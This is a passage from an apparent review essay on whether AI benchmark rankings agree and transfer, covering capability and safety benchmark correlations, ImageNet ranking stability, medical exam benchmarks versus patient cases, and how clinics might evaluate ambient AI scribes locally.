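Researchers could also change a drug's dose in a transcript and see whether the model still writes the original dose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar test of Kimi K3.1, which had stated grading rules that appear only in a programming benchmark's hidden tests. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept following the old rule.

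## Whether same-ability benchmarks agree in other fields

Studies of clinical notes compare two or three benchmarks at a time, usually with fewer than 15 systems. Reasoning, safety and image recognition have many more benchmarks, and researchers have run dozens of models on them. Image-recognition benchmarks usually rank models in the same order. Reasoning benchmarks agree with one another, but they agree about as well with benchmarks for other abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree.

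### The multitrait-multimethod design

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. For AI, the traits might be writing notes and answering medical questions, and the methods might be word overlap and an LLM judge. Measuring each trait with each method gives four tests, and so six correlations between them. The values in the table are invented.

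| Pair of tests | Shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by word overlap, notes by LLM judge | Ability | 0.6 |
| Answers by word overlap, answers by LLM judge | Ability | 0.5 |
| Notes by word overlap, answers by word overlap | Method | 0.3 |
| Notes by LLM judge, answers by LLM judge | Method | 0.4 |
| Notes by word overlap, answers by LLM judge | Neither | 0.2 |
| Notes by LLM judge, answers by word overlap | Neither | 0.2 |

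Here, tests of the same ability correlate most strongly even though their methods differ, which suggests that there are two distinct abilities. If the pairs that share only a method correlated at 0.7, the scores would depend more on how well a model suits the scoring method than on its ability. If all six correlations were 0.8, the tests would agree closely but would not distinguish the two abilities.

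Existing AI benchmarks do not fill such a table evenly, so Desai and colleagues adapted the design. They sorted benchmarks by the ability or behavior each is supposed to measure, which they call its concept. They then compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks that share a concept with the average between benchmarks that have different concepts.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

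The study ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The capability benchmarks are meant to test reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety benchmarks are meant to test refusal (declining harmful requests), over-refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior. None of the benchmarks tests note writing. The closest are two summarization benchmarks and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

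Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. The other four ranked three models in a different order from HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, and the outputs suggested formatting problems. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, called for a one-word answer, but 52 of the benchmark's 1,000 items needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on those 52 items. Comparing only three models is a crude check because two random orderings of three models match one time in six.

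Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, so a model that scored as safe on one could score as unsafe on another with the same label.

Excluding summarization, capability benchmarks that tested different concepts agreed as closely as those that tested the same concept, with an average difference of 0.00. Knowing that two benchmarks both test reasoning therefore did not help predict how well their rankings would agree.

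Summarization, the concept most relevant to clinical notes, was the exception, as its rankings differed from those of the other capability benchmarks. But the study had only two summarization benchmarks, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Both use news articles, and they are the only benchmarks in the study scored with ROUGE-2. The result could reflect a separate summarizing ability or the shared metric.

### Testing for one trait or two

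Two models can have the same total score but succeed on different items, so Desai and colleagues also analyzed answers to individual items. For 37 benchmarks with answers marked right or wrong, they used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level on the trait and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula in two ways. One gave each model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each.

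Suppose a model's level, θ, is 2 on one benchmark and 0 on the other. On items of difficulty 0, it answers 88% correctly on the first benchmark and 50% on the second. A single θ of 1 would predict 73% on both, so separate values would fit better. If the model's level were the same on both benchmarks, a second θ would not improve the fit.

The researchers estimated the values from 80% of the answers and predicted the other 20%. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The table shows the average increase in AUC when each benchmark had its own θ.

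| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate traits helped nearly three times as much within safety concepts as within capability concepts, which matches the results for rankings. They helped slightly less when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark than when it was paired with another reasoning benchmark. By this test, reasoning and knowledge are no more distinct from each other than two reasoning benchmarks are.

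Refusal and over-refusal could both depend on a single trait, caution, despite the large gain for the pair. A cautious model declines more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which would raise one score and lower the other. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of −0.42. The formula cannot represent a trait with opposite effects on the two scores because a higher θ always makes success more likely. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior to avoid this problem, but they do not mention doing so for over-refusal.

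The two analyses sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlate fairly highly, at 0.57, but separate traits improve the AUC by 0.063. Desai and colleagues do not treat either result as decisive. Their confidence intervals for the gains are very narrow, for example 0.0319 to 0.0326 within safety concepts, but the intervals come from resampling items, and a different selection of models or benchmarks could change the figures much more.

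### Shared format and shared concept

Two benchmarks may also agree because they share an answer format. Desai and colleagues tested this on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched against a fixed answer, and free text graded by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the researchers reduced the formats to two, LLM-judged and other, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

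The regression may exaggerate the effect of format, because format and concept overlap heavily in these benchmarks. LLM judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so being graded by an LLM judge nearly coincides with testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may also agree because strong models do well on both, but their agreement would count as an effect of format in the two-way comparison. The one refusal benchmark not graded by an LLM judge, a multiple-choice test, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of the other refusal benchmarks. This is better evidence for a format effect, but it comes from only one benchmark.

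The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison, since several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations within a benchmark were 0.72 higher on average. A model might have similar levels of both kinds of bias, which would explain some of the agreement within benchmarks but not why gender scores from different benchmarks disagree.

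### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

Some benchmarks agree better with tests of another ability than with tests of the ability they are meant to measure. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

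Desai and colleagues compared the average strength of correlations between benchmarks, ignoring their sign. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. It asks models to predict people's incomes from details such as education, race and gender, so a model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps between groups. As a check, the researchers also tested OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which correlated more strongly with benchmarks of its own concept than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by at least 0.52.

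Developers can therefore mistake better reasoning for lower bias. BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure from the study that appeared in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Note benchmarks could have a similar problem. In Arias-Duart and colleagues' study, the ACI-Bench ranking by Prometheus scores agreed better with two medical question benchmarks than with MTS-Dialog, but eleven models are too few to justify reclassifying ACI-Bench.

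### What the labels leave open

Nearly all of these results held when Desai and colleagues analyzed models released before October 2024 separately from later ones. The gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts was 0.38 among the newer models and 0.21 among the older ones. Replacing the default LLM judge on four benchmarks also made little difference.

The researchers do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several behaviors that need not occur together. They compare this to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. The total can be useful even if a baby's color and heart rate do not change together. Safety also depends on the user, the setting and the standard that the evaluator applies.

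The concept labels are broad too. The reasoning group includes school mathematics, law-school admission questions, and deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Developers often describe what their benchmarks measure so loosely that it is hard to tell whether a test is faulty or based on a different definition. "Clinical note generation" is a similarly broad label.

### The case that rankings transfer

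Image recognition provides the best evidence that rankings carry over to new tests. In its most influential benchmark, ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

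Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one. AlexNet, a well-known early model, ranked 64th on both. A straight line described the relation between old and new scores well. For CIFAR-10 it was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

Two models that scored 93% and 96% on the old test would be expected to score about 84% and 90% on the new one, so the better model's lead would grow. The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test. They should have lost the most if developers had simply tuned their models to the old test images, so this result counts against that explanation.

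In Campbell and Fiske's terms, however, this mainly shows that the measurement is repeatable, because Recht and colleagues made the new test as similar to the old one as they could. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible. It is the same size, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, but shares none of ImageNet's categories. Software chose the images from the web by their captions, without human labeling, so many labels are wrong.

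They trained nine model designs from scratch on this dataset, giving each the same budget for training and tuning. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order, and the relative improvements from one to the next were similar.

Model rankings on ImageNet also stay largely the same whether the metric allows one guess per image or five, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of benchmark validity.

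Hardt argues from results like these that a benchmark's rankings are more useful than its scores. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and in his 2025 book of the same title. If this also held for clinical notes, a clinic could ignore the exact scores on ACI-Bench and choose the top model.

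Hardt does not think the stability of the ImageNet era extends to today's language-model benchmarks. One reason is that nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on, a problem the train-before-test method tries to correct for. Another is that many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, so adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

For example, suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over two tasks. Model A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second. A's ranks become 1 and 3, and B's stay at 2 and 1. B now leads with an average rank of 1.5 to A's 2, although neither model has changed.

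Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether ImageNet was a good guide to progress in designing models. They caution against taking their result as evidence that benchmark scores measure a model's capabilities.

### How general strength produces agreement

Two benchmarks can rank models very similarly even if they test different abilities. Larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will agree to some extent if the models differ enough in overall strength.

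Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a special skill that only that benchmark requires. The formula for familiarity with a benchmark then applies here too, with the special skill in place of familiarity:

r = g² / (g² + s²),

where g² is the variance of general strength among the models and s² is the variance of each special skill. If general strength varies three times as much as the special skills, measured by standard deviation, r is 9/10, or 0.9. If it varies a third as much, r is only 0.1. The benchmarks are the same in both cases. Only the selection of models has changed.

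A correlation of 0.9 between two note benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of a shared note-writing ability if the models ranged from very small to very large. A fairer test would first remove the effect of general strength, for example with a partial correlation:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with a measure of general strength. If the two note benchmarks correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 with general strength, the partial correlation is only 0.28. If they correlate just 0.50 with general strength, it is 0.73, and something more specific must connect them.

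Desai and colleagues did not correct for models' general strength, which could explain why their capability concepts looked so alike. They name this as a limitation and suggest removing the main component that all the benchmarks share. But removing it would not always help a buyer, because general language ability is part of what makes a model good at writing notes.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between benchmarks as a measure of their quality. A benchmark's consistency score is its average Kendall's tau with other benchmarks in the same domain. Scores above 0.7 count as high, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, and below 0.4 as low. A tau of 0.7 means that two benchmarks put 85% of model pairs in the same order.

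They ran 11 models on five benchmarks in each of three domains: mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. Consistency ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, so every benchmark was at least moderately consistent. By the same cut-offs, ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog had moderate agreement in Arias-Duart and colleagues' study when scored by bits per byte (tau = 0.44) and low agreement when scored with Prometheus (tau = −0.02). The cut-offs are only a convention, and with 11 models, chance could easily move a benchmark from one category to another.

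Benchmarks can have high consistency scores without measuring the same ability. The knowledge and understanding domain combines exam questions with two tests of following instructions and one of emotional intelligence. These abilities are very different, but the emotional-intelligence test has a consistency of 0.75, slightly above the average for the mathematics benchmarks. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so the high score likely reflects differences in their general strength. Reporting tau between domains as well would have tested this.

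A low consistency score does not prove that a benchmark is bad either. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks but the highest overall quality score, which also counted how well a benchmark separated models and whether larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. AIME has only 30 questions, and at least one model got none right, which would make its ranking of models less stable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge other benchmarks risks circularity, which is partly why they included the other two measures.

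### Other items for the same skill

General strength has less effect when the models are similar in size. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Its tool takes a user's description of a skill, such as solving puzzles, and searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmarks for those that seem to test it.

The researchers chose skills that already had a dedicated benchmark and for which human reviewers had judged the items the tool found at least partly relevant on average. For each skill, they ranked the models on the benchmark and again on those items.

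The tool often found only a small number of items, and small samples produce unstable rankings. To allow for this, the researchers drew equally small samples from the dedicated benchmark and calculated

divergence = tau between a small sample and the full benchmark − tau between the items found and a small sample.

A divergence near zero means that the new items preserve the ranking about as well as a small sample of the original items. The divergence was close to zero for some skills but large for others, and the two rankings were sometimes unrelated or reversed. For instance, some of the top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism fell nearly to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead.

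Diddee and colleagues looked through the items for reasons. Sometimes the scoring had changed along with the format, as in the Hinduism example. In other cases, one label covered different tasks. "Solving puzzles" included counting colored objects on a desk and helping a beginner with a crossword. The setting could also differ. One programming item required a short function, while another involved explaining an algorithm to a job interviewer.

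These reversals are less certain than they look. Eight models give only a rough estimate of agreement, and a skill could stay in the comparison even if reviewers rated its items' average relevance at only 0.5 out of 1. The researchers also tried five descriptions of each skill. According to one passage in the appendix, they chose, for each model, the description whose items gave that model its highest score. If so, some models in the same ranking may have answered different items, and that alone could change their order.

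### Where the order of models holds

Model rankings agreed most across benchmarks in image recognition, where the models differed greatly in strength and most images had one accepted answer. Both conditions hold less well as models improve, and the rankings then agree less.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with their accuracy on a more careful set of new labels. The two accuracies had a close linear relationship among the weaker half of the models, but a looser one among the stronger half. By then, several models matched the new labels better than the original labels did, so scoring well on the original test partly meant reproducing its mistakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. In clinical note generation, nearly every item has more than one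 acceptable answer.

Narrowing the range of models also weakens the correlation between benchmarks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, adapted 19 ImageNet models to six practical tasks, such as grading eye disease from retinal photographs and identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. Across all 19, models with higher ImageNet accuracy seemed to do better on these tasks. Among models above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlations between ImageNet accuracy and task performance were only 0.05 to 0.44.

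The highest of these was for detecting melanoma, and even there 10 more points on ImageNet came with only about half a point more on the task. On the retinal photographs, a better ImageNet model made almost no difference, but varying the colors and angles of the training images improved results, so the models had not reached the limit of the task. Kornblith and others had earlier found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results on photographs collected from the web, as ImageNet's own were. Fang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy is a poorer guide to images gathered for practical work. A clinic using a note benchmark faces both difficulties, since it usually compares strong models and its visits differ from the benchmark's.

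Benchmarks can also disagree because different things make them hard. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) studied methods that stop models from relying on misleading clues. In the Waterbirds benchmark, most water birds appear against water, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. The best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another benchmark for the same problem. Both benchmarks separated the methods well, so saturation did not cause the disagreement.

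Bell and colleagues measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty came from the misleading clue. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on uncommon combinations, such as a water bird on land. They then compared how well the two models predicted the group of images with the worst results:

K = log(likelihood under the reweighted model / likelihood under the normal model)

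A high K means the clue causes much of the difficulty. Waterbirds had a K of 1.32, while NICO++ had a K of −0.47, so the clue was not the main obstacle in NICO++. Several benchmarks, including Waterbirds, agreed most closely with others that had a similar K. The researchers therefore advise using the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data to choose a method.

For note benchmarks, a comparable measure might be the share of the reference note that the conversation supports, which is far higher for ACI-Bench than for the rehabilitation sessions in Pitt-Bench. If this share explains why rankings differ, benchmarks with similar shares should rank models more similarly. Testing this would require running the same models, with the same scoring rule, on many more note benchmarks than the two or three that studies usually compare.

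## Testing whether a benchmark predicts results in a given clinic

Suppose model A ranks above model B on a public benchmark for clinical notes. A clinic choosing between them needs to know whether A will also write better notes for the clinic's own patients. This is a question about predictive validity, which is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test.

The correlation that matters to a clinic is between a public benchmark's ranking of systems and their ranking on the clinic's own visits. Agreement between two benchmarks does not establish this correlation. In Faisal's study, ACI-Bench and PriMock57 ranked 12 systems in much the same order. But both consist of acted visits in English, so both rankings could be wrong for a clinic whose patients speak Dutch, or one whose therapists write down things that nobody says aloud. If two benchmarks disagree, one of them may still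 predict the clinic's results well.

### Exam scores and performance on patient cases

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should check medical benchmarks against real records before using them to judge models. They tried this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and converted each answer to a standard code. They then searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten progress notes with the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". The models had to make the corresponding decision for these patients without answer choices.

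| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on patient cases | Accuracy on cases matched to correctly answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation (rho) between models' results on the exam and on the patient cases is −0.04, calculated from Alaa and colleagues' table, though they call the correlation modest. Llama 3 ranks sixth on the exam and first on the patient cases. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.74, so the result does not rule out a fairly strong relationship. GPT-4 often failed to answer on the patient cases, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge, but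 rho is still only 0.12 without it.

The last column is the researchers' main measure of predictive validity. They write it as

α = P(correct on patient case | correct on MedQA).

They found that α was not much higher than a model's overall accuracy on patient cases, and concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct decision in practice. But the overall figure includes the same cases, so the comparison understates the difference. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on cases matched to questions that the model got wrong. If p is accuracy on MedQA and R is accuracy on all patient cases, and every question has the same number of cases, this is

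(R − αp) / (1 − p).

The result is about 0.09 for PMY MedLlama, compared with an α of 0.45, and 0.26 for GPT-4, compared with an α of 0.29. PMY MedLlama's exam answers therefore helped predict which topics it could handle, even though the models' total scores did not predict which model would do best.

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, covered many more models by combining published studies. They correlated 702 results for 85 models, drawn from 168 studies of clinical tasks, with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor, with an average rho of 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at about 0.79, so judging them by their agreement would overstate how well they predict clinical results.

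| Type of clinical task | Tasks | Rho with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information | 13 | 0.28 |

Of these tasks, extracting information from clinical text is the most similar to note writing, and MedQA scores predicted performance on it least well. A good exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model will pick out the right facts from a conversation.

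Kim and Yoon describe the clinical results as real-world performance, but 78% of them came from written case descriptions, quizzes or board exams. Scores on one exam can be expected to predict scores on other exams. The studies also compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, the rank correlation (rho) can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so it is very rough for any one task. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon filled them in with estimates.

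The models' general ability probably accounts for much of MedQA's correlation with the clinical results (rho = 0.59). GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, correlated with those results almost as strongly (0.54), as did HumanEval, which tests programming (0.52). A clinic that used MedQA to choose between a large model and a small one might choose well, but it would do nearly as well with GSM8K.

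Models often score much lower on practical tasks than on exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based ones. Such a gap matters to a clinic deciding whether to use a model at all, but the models can still rank in the same order on both kinds of test.

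### Local evaluations by clinicians

In two recent evaluations, clinicians rated notes from commercial ambient scribes, products that record a visit and draft the note. *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared Autoscriber, Juvoly and OurMind at a university hospital in Groningen. Staff acted out ten scripted consultations, five in ear, nose and throat medicine and five in cancer surgery. In some, a companion joined in, a nurse interrupted, or the patient kept changing the subject or spoke the regional dialect.

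Two physicians wrote reference summaries in the hospital's usual format. Eight clinicians then rated each section of the generated notes from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Four of them rated every section, and the other four, all senior clinicians, each rated some. OurMind averaged 4.26, Juvoly 4.00 and Autoscriber 3.82. Juvoly and Autoscriber had the same median, 4.2, so Autoscriber's lower average came from a few poor sections.

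Hoekman and colleagues did not test the differences between systems for statistical significance. If the 117 section scores per system were independent, OurMind's lead of 0.44 over Autoscriber would be nearly four standard errors. But four of the five scripts in each specialty shared the same clinical content, so the ten recordings cover little more than two cases. On one treatment plan for a patient with bowel cancer, Autoscriber scored highest (4.4), ahead of OurMind (4.1) and Juvoly (3.0). A different choice of cases could easily change the overall order.

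The hospital learned from the evaluation that all three products could produce usable notes in Dutch and that scores were lowest, at 3.77, for consultations in dialect. An English benchmark could not have shown either. The results don't establish which product is best now, because the tests took place in December 2024 and the results appeared in October 2026. The researchers also did not run the products on a public benchmark, so it is unknown whether one would have predicted how the products ranked. They recruited vendors from companies already collaborating with the hospital and don't describe hiding the products' names from the raters.

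In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in general medicine, pediatrics, obstetrics and gynecology, orthopedics, and cardiology. For each visit, Suki, a commercial AI scribe, wrote one note, and a specialist who had not been at the visit wrote another from the same recording. Two reviewers from the same field rated both notes on ten qualities, without knowing the source of either, and said which they preferred.

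The specialists' notes scored slightly higher on average, 4.25 against 4.20 out of 5, but reviewers preferred Suki's note 47% of the time and the specialist's 39%. Suki's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80) and lower for succinctness (3.72 against 4.40). The average weights both qualities equally, while a reviewer choosing between two notes may care more about thoroughness. Reviewers also reported invented content in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comments that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product.

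Preferences differed by specialty. The two reviewers in obstetrics and gynecology preferred the specialist's note 88% and 65% of the time, while the two in cardiology preferred Suki's note 70% and 50% of the time. But only one specialist per field wrote notes, so the differences may reflect how well those five people write. The study also tested only one AI system, so it could not rank products or test a benchmark's predictions.

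Suki AI, the company that makes the scribe, employed some of the researchers and supplied the recordings from its own database. The visits therefore came from clinicians who already used the product and may have learned to speak in ways that suit it. The team screened 930 visits, and only 126 qualified, partly because recordings could not contain anything that identified the patient. Visits with no names or other personal details may be simpler than most.

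### Running a local test

A clinic could avoid many of these problems with a test along the following lines.

1. Draw visits at random from the clinic's recent work, with the patients' consent, and keep the usual mix of specialties, lengths and languages. If the clinic does telephone consultations, the sample should include them. Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes turned patients' histories into physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination was possible.

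2. Agree on what a good note looks like before anyone sees the systems' output. Several clinicians should settle the layout, the length and what to leave out, then write reference notes or checklists. They should mark any fact that the conversation does not contain. A second clinician should check the references, because expert notes also have errors. When Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had clinicians review 40 ACI-Bench reference notes, all 40 left out at least one discussed fact that belonged in the note, and 32 contained at least one unsupported sentence.

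3. Run every system on every visit, in the form in which the clinic would use it. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for respiratory medicine, advises institutions to test the exact model version and configuration. All systems should receive the same input. In Fox and colleagues' audit, one product received transcripts while the other two listened to audio, which is one reason the researchers decline to rank them.

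4. Remove product names and distinctive formatting, shuffle the notes, and have at least two clinicians rate each one. Each rater should see all the systems' notes for a visit, so that a strict rater lowers every system's score equally. Palm and colleagues had one such rater in cardiology. Raters should record omissions, false statements and excess length separately, as well as which note they would rather sign.

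5. Compare the local order with the public one, noting which pairs of systems changed places and how far apart they were on each test.

6. Report the uncertainty. Suppose that raters prefer system A's note for 34 visits and system B's for 20, with no preference for another six. A wins 63% of the visits with a preference, but the 95% interval runs from just under 50% to 75%. The clinic has some reason to choose A, but B could still be as good. When a visit has several ratings, the calculation should treat the visit as one unit, because ratings of the same conversation are not independent.

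Testing three systems locally can help a clinic choose one, but it doesn't show whether the public benchmark is a good predictor. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so the local ranking would match the public one by chance one time in six. Validating a benchmark requires many more systems, or results from many clinics.

The clinic also has to decide what counts as a better product, since a note that raters like may not save doctors any time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomized trial that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, doctors with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than a control group. Doctors with DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges for the two products overlap widely, so the trial does not establish that Nabla saves more time than DAX Copilot. A clinic could use ratings to rule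 out products that write unsafe notes, then measure how much time the remaining ones save during a trial period.

Another option is to measure how much doctors edit the drafts. *KnowBench* (2026), from the scribe vendor Knowtex, does this for more than a million signed notes and reports a score of 97.99% for the work its product removes. The scores for all specialties fall within a two-point range. Doctors may make few edits because a draft is good or because they are too busy to read it closely. The measure also depends on records that the vendor often controls. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 7,545 notes, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes.

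Automated error counts are cheaper than human raters but may not match doctors' opinions of a note. Gupta and colleagues, who work for Suki AI, compared these counts with doctors' ratings of 1,446 notes from everyday use. Notes with more detected errors had lower ratings on average, but the correlation was only −0.15. The ratings were optional and came from one site, so they may be a poor measure of quality.

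### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If the models rank differently on the local test than on the public benchmark, the clinic will not know whether the conversations, the reference notes or the metric caused the change. A crossed design can separate their effects by comparing the same models under every combination of the local and public versions of these three parts.

The table shows invented results for models A and B. Both write notes from public and local conversations, using the same prompt. For each conversation, clinicians write a long reference note in the public benchmark's style and a short one in the clinic's style. The researchers score the models' notes by word overlap with each reference and with a checklist of the facts in it. The figures are A's lead over B in points out of 100, so a negative number means B is ahead.

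| Conversations | Reference notes | Word overlap | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Long | +6 | +2 |
| Public | Short | −5 | +1 |
| Local | Long | +5 | +2 |
| Local | Short | −6 | +1 |

When notes are scored by word overlap, A leads B by 6 points on the public benchmark but trails by 6 in the clinic's own test. Changing only the conversations changes A's lead by at most one point, while changing only the reference notes changes it by 11 points under word overlap and by one point under the checklist. The reversal therefore comes from scoring by word overlap against the clinic's short reference notes. A probably writes longer notes than B, and the clinic can decide whether its doctors would mind the extra length.

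Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one part depends on another. A study that compared the two reference styles using only the checklist would have missed it.

Most of this design needs no new model output, because researchers can rescore the same notes against another reference or with another metric. ACI-Bench already has the second set of references by Wang, Gao and colleagues, but those omit examination findings, so a comparison would have to leave them out. The design could also vary the prompt, since the better of two prompts on ACI-Bench was the worse one on Hossain and colleagues' therapy sessions.

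Some studies already vary one part and hold the rest fixed. *Beyond WER* (2026) adds background noise to recorded consultations and compares the notes with those from the clean recordings. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses two clinicians' scoring guides and one written by a language model to rank notes that seven versions of one scribe wrote for 823 cases.

Fox and colleagues' audit shows how much the review standard can affect the number of errors confirmed. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 consultations, including all 57 in PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench. Language models proposed possible errors, then checked them under a strict instruction to reject any they could reasonably defend. When the researchers had the same model review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, with the same notes and settings but a lenient instruction, the share it confirmed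 rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

The new instruction also changed how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, the highest share of confirmed errors was 4.5 times the lowest, but under the lenient one only 1.2 times. Two products swapped places, while the third had the lowest share both times. The two that swapped were already close in the full audit, where 40% and 42% of their notes had at least one confirmed error. A clinic could trust the result for the third product more than the order of the other two, though the third was also the only one that received transcripts.

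### Costs of local tests and uses of public benchmarks

Local tests take a lot of clinicians' time. A test with 60 visits and three systems produces 180 notes to rate. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every note, the rating takes 60 hours in total, and someone also has to write 60 reference notes. Many tests are therefore much smaller. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, practical constraints limited the quality comparison to 18 pairs of notes.

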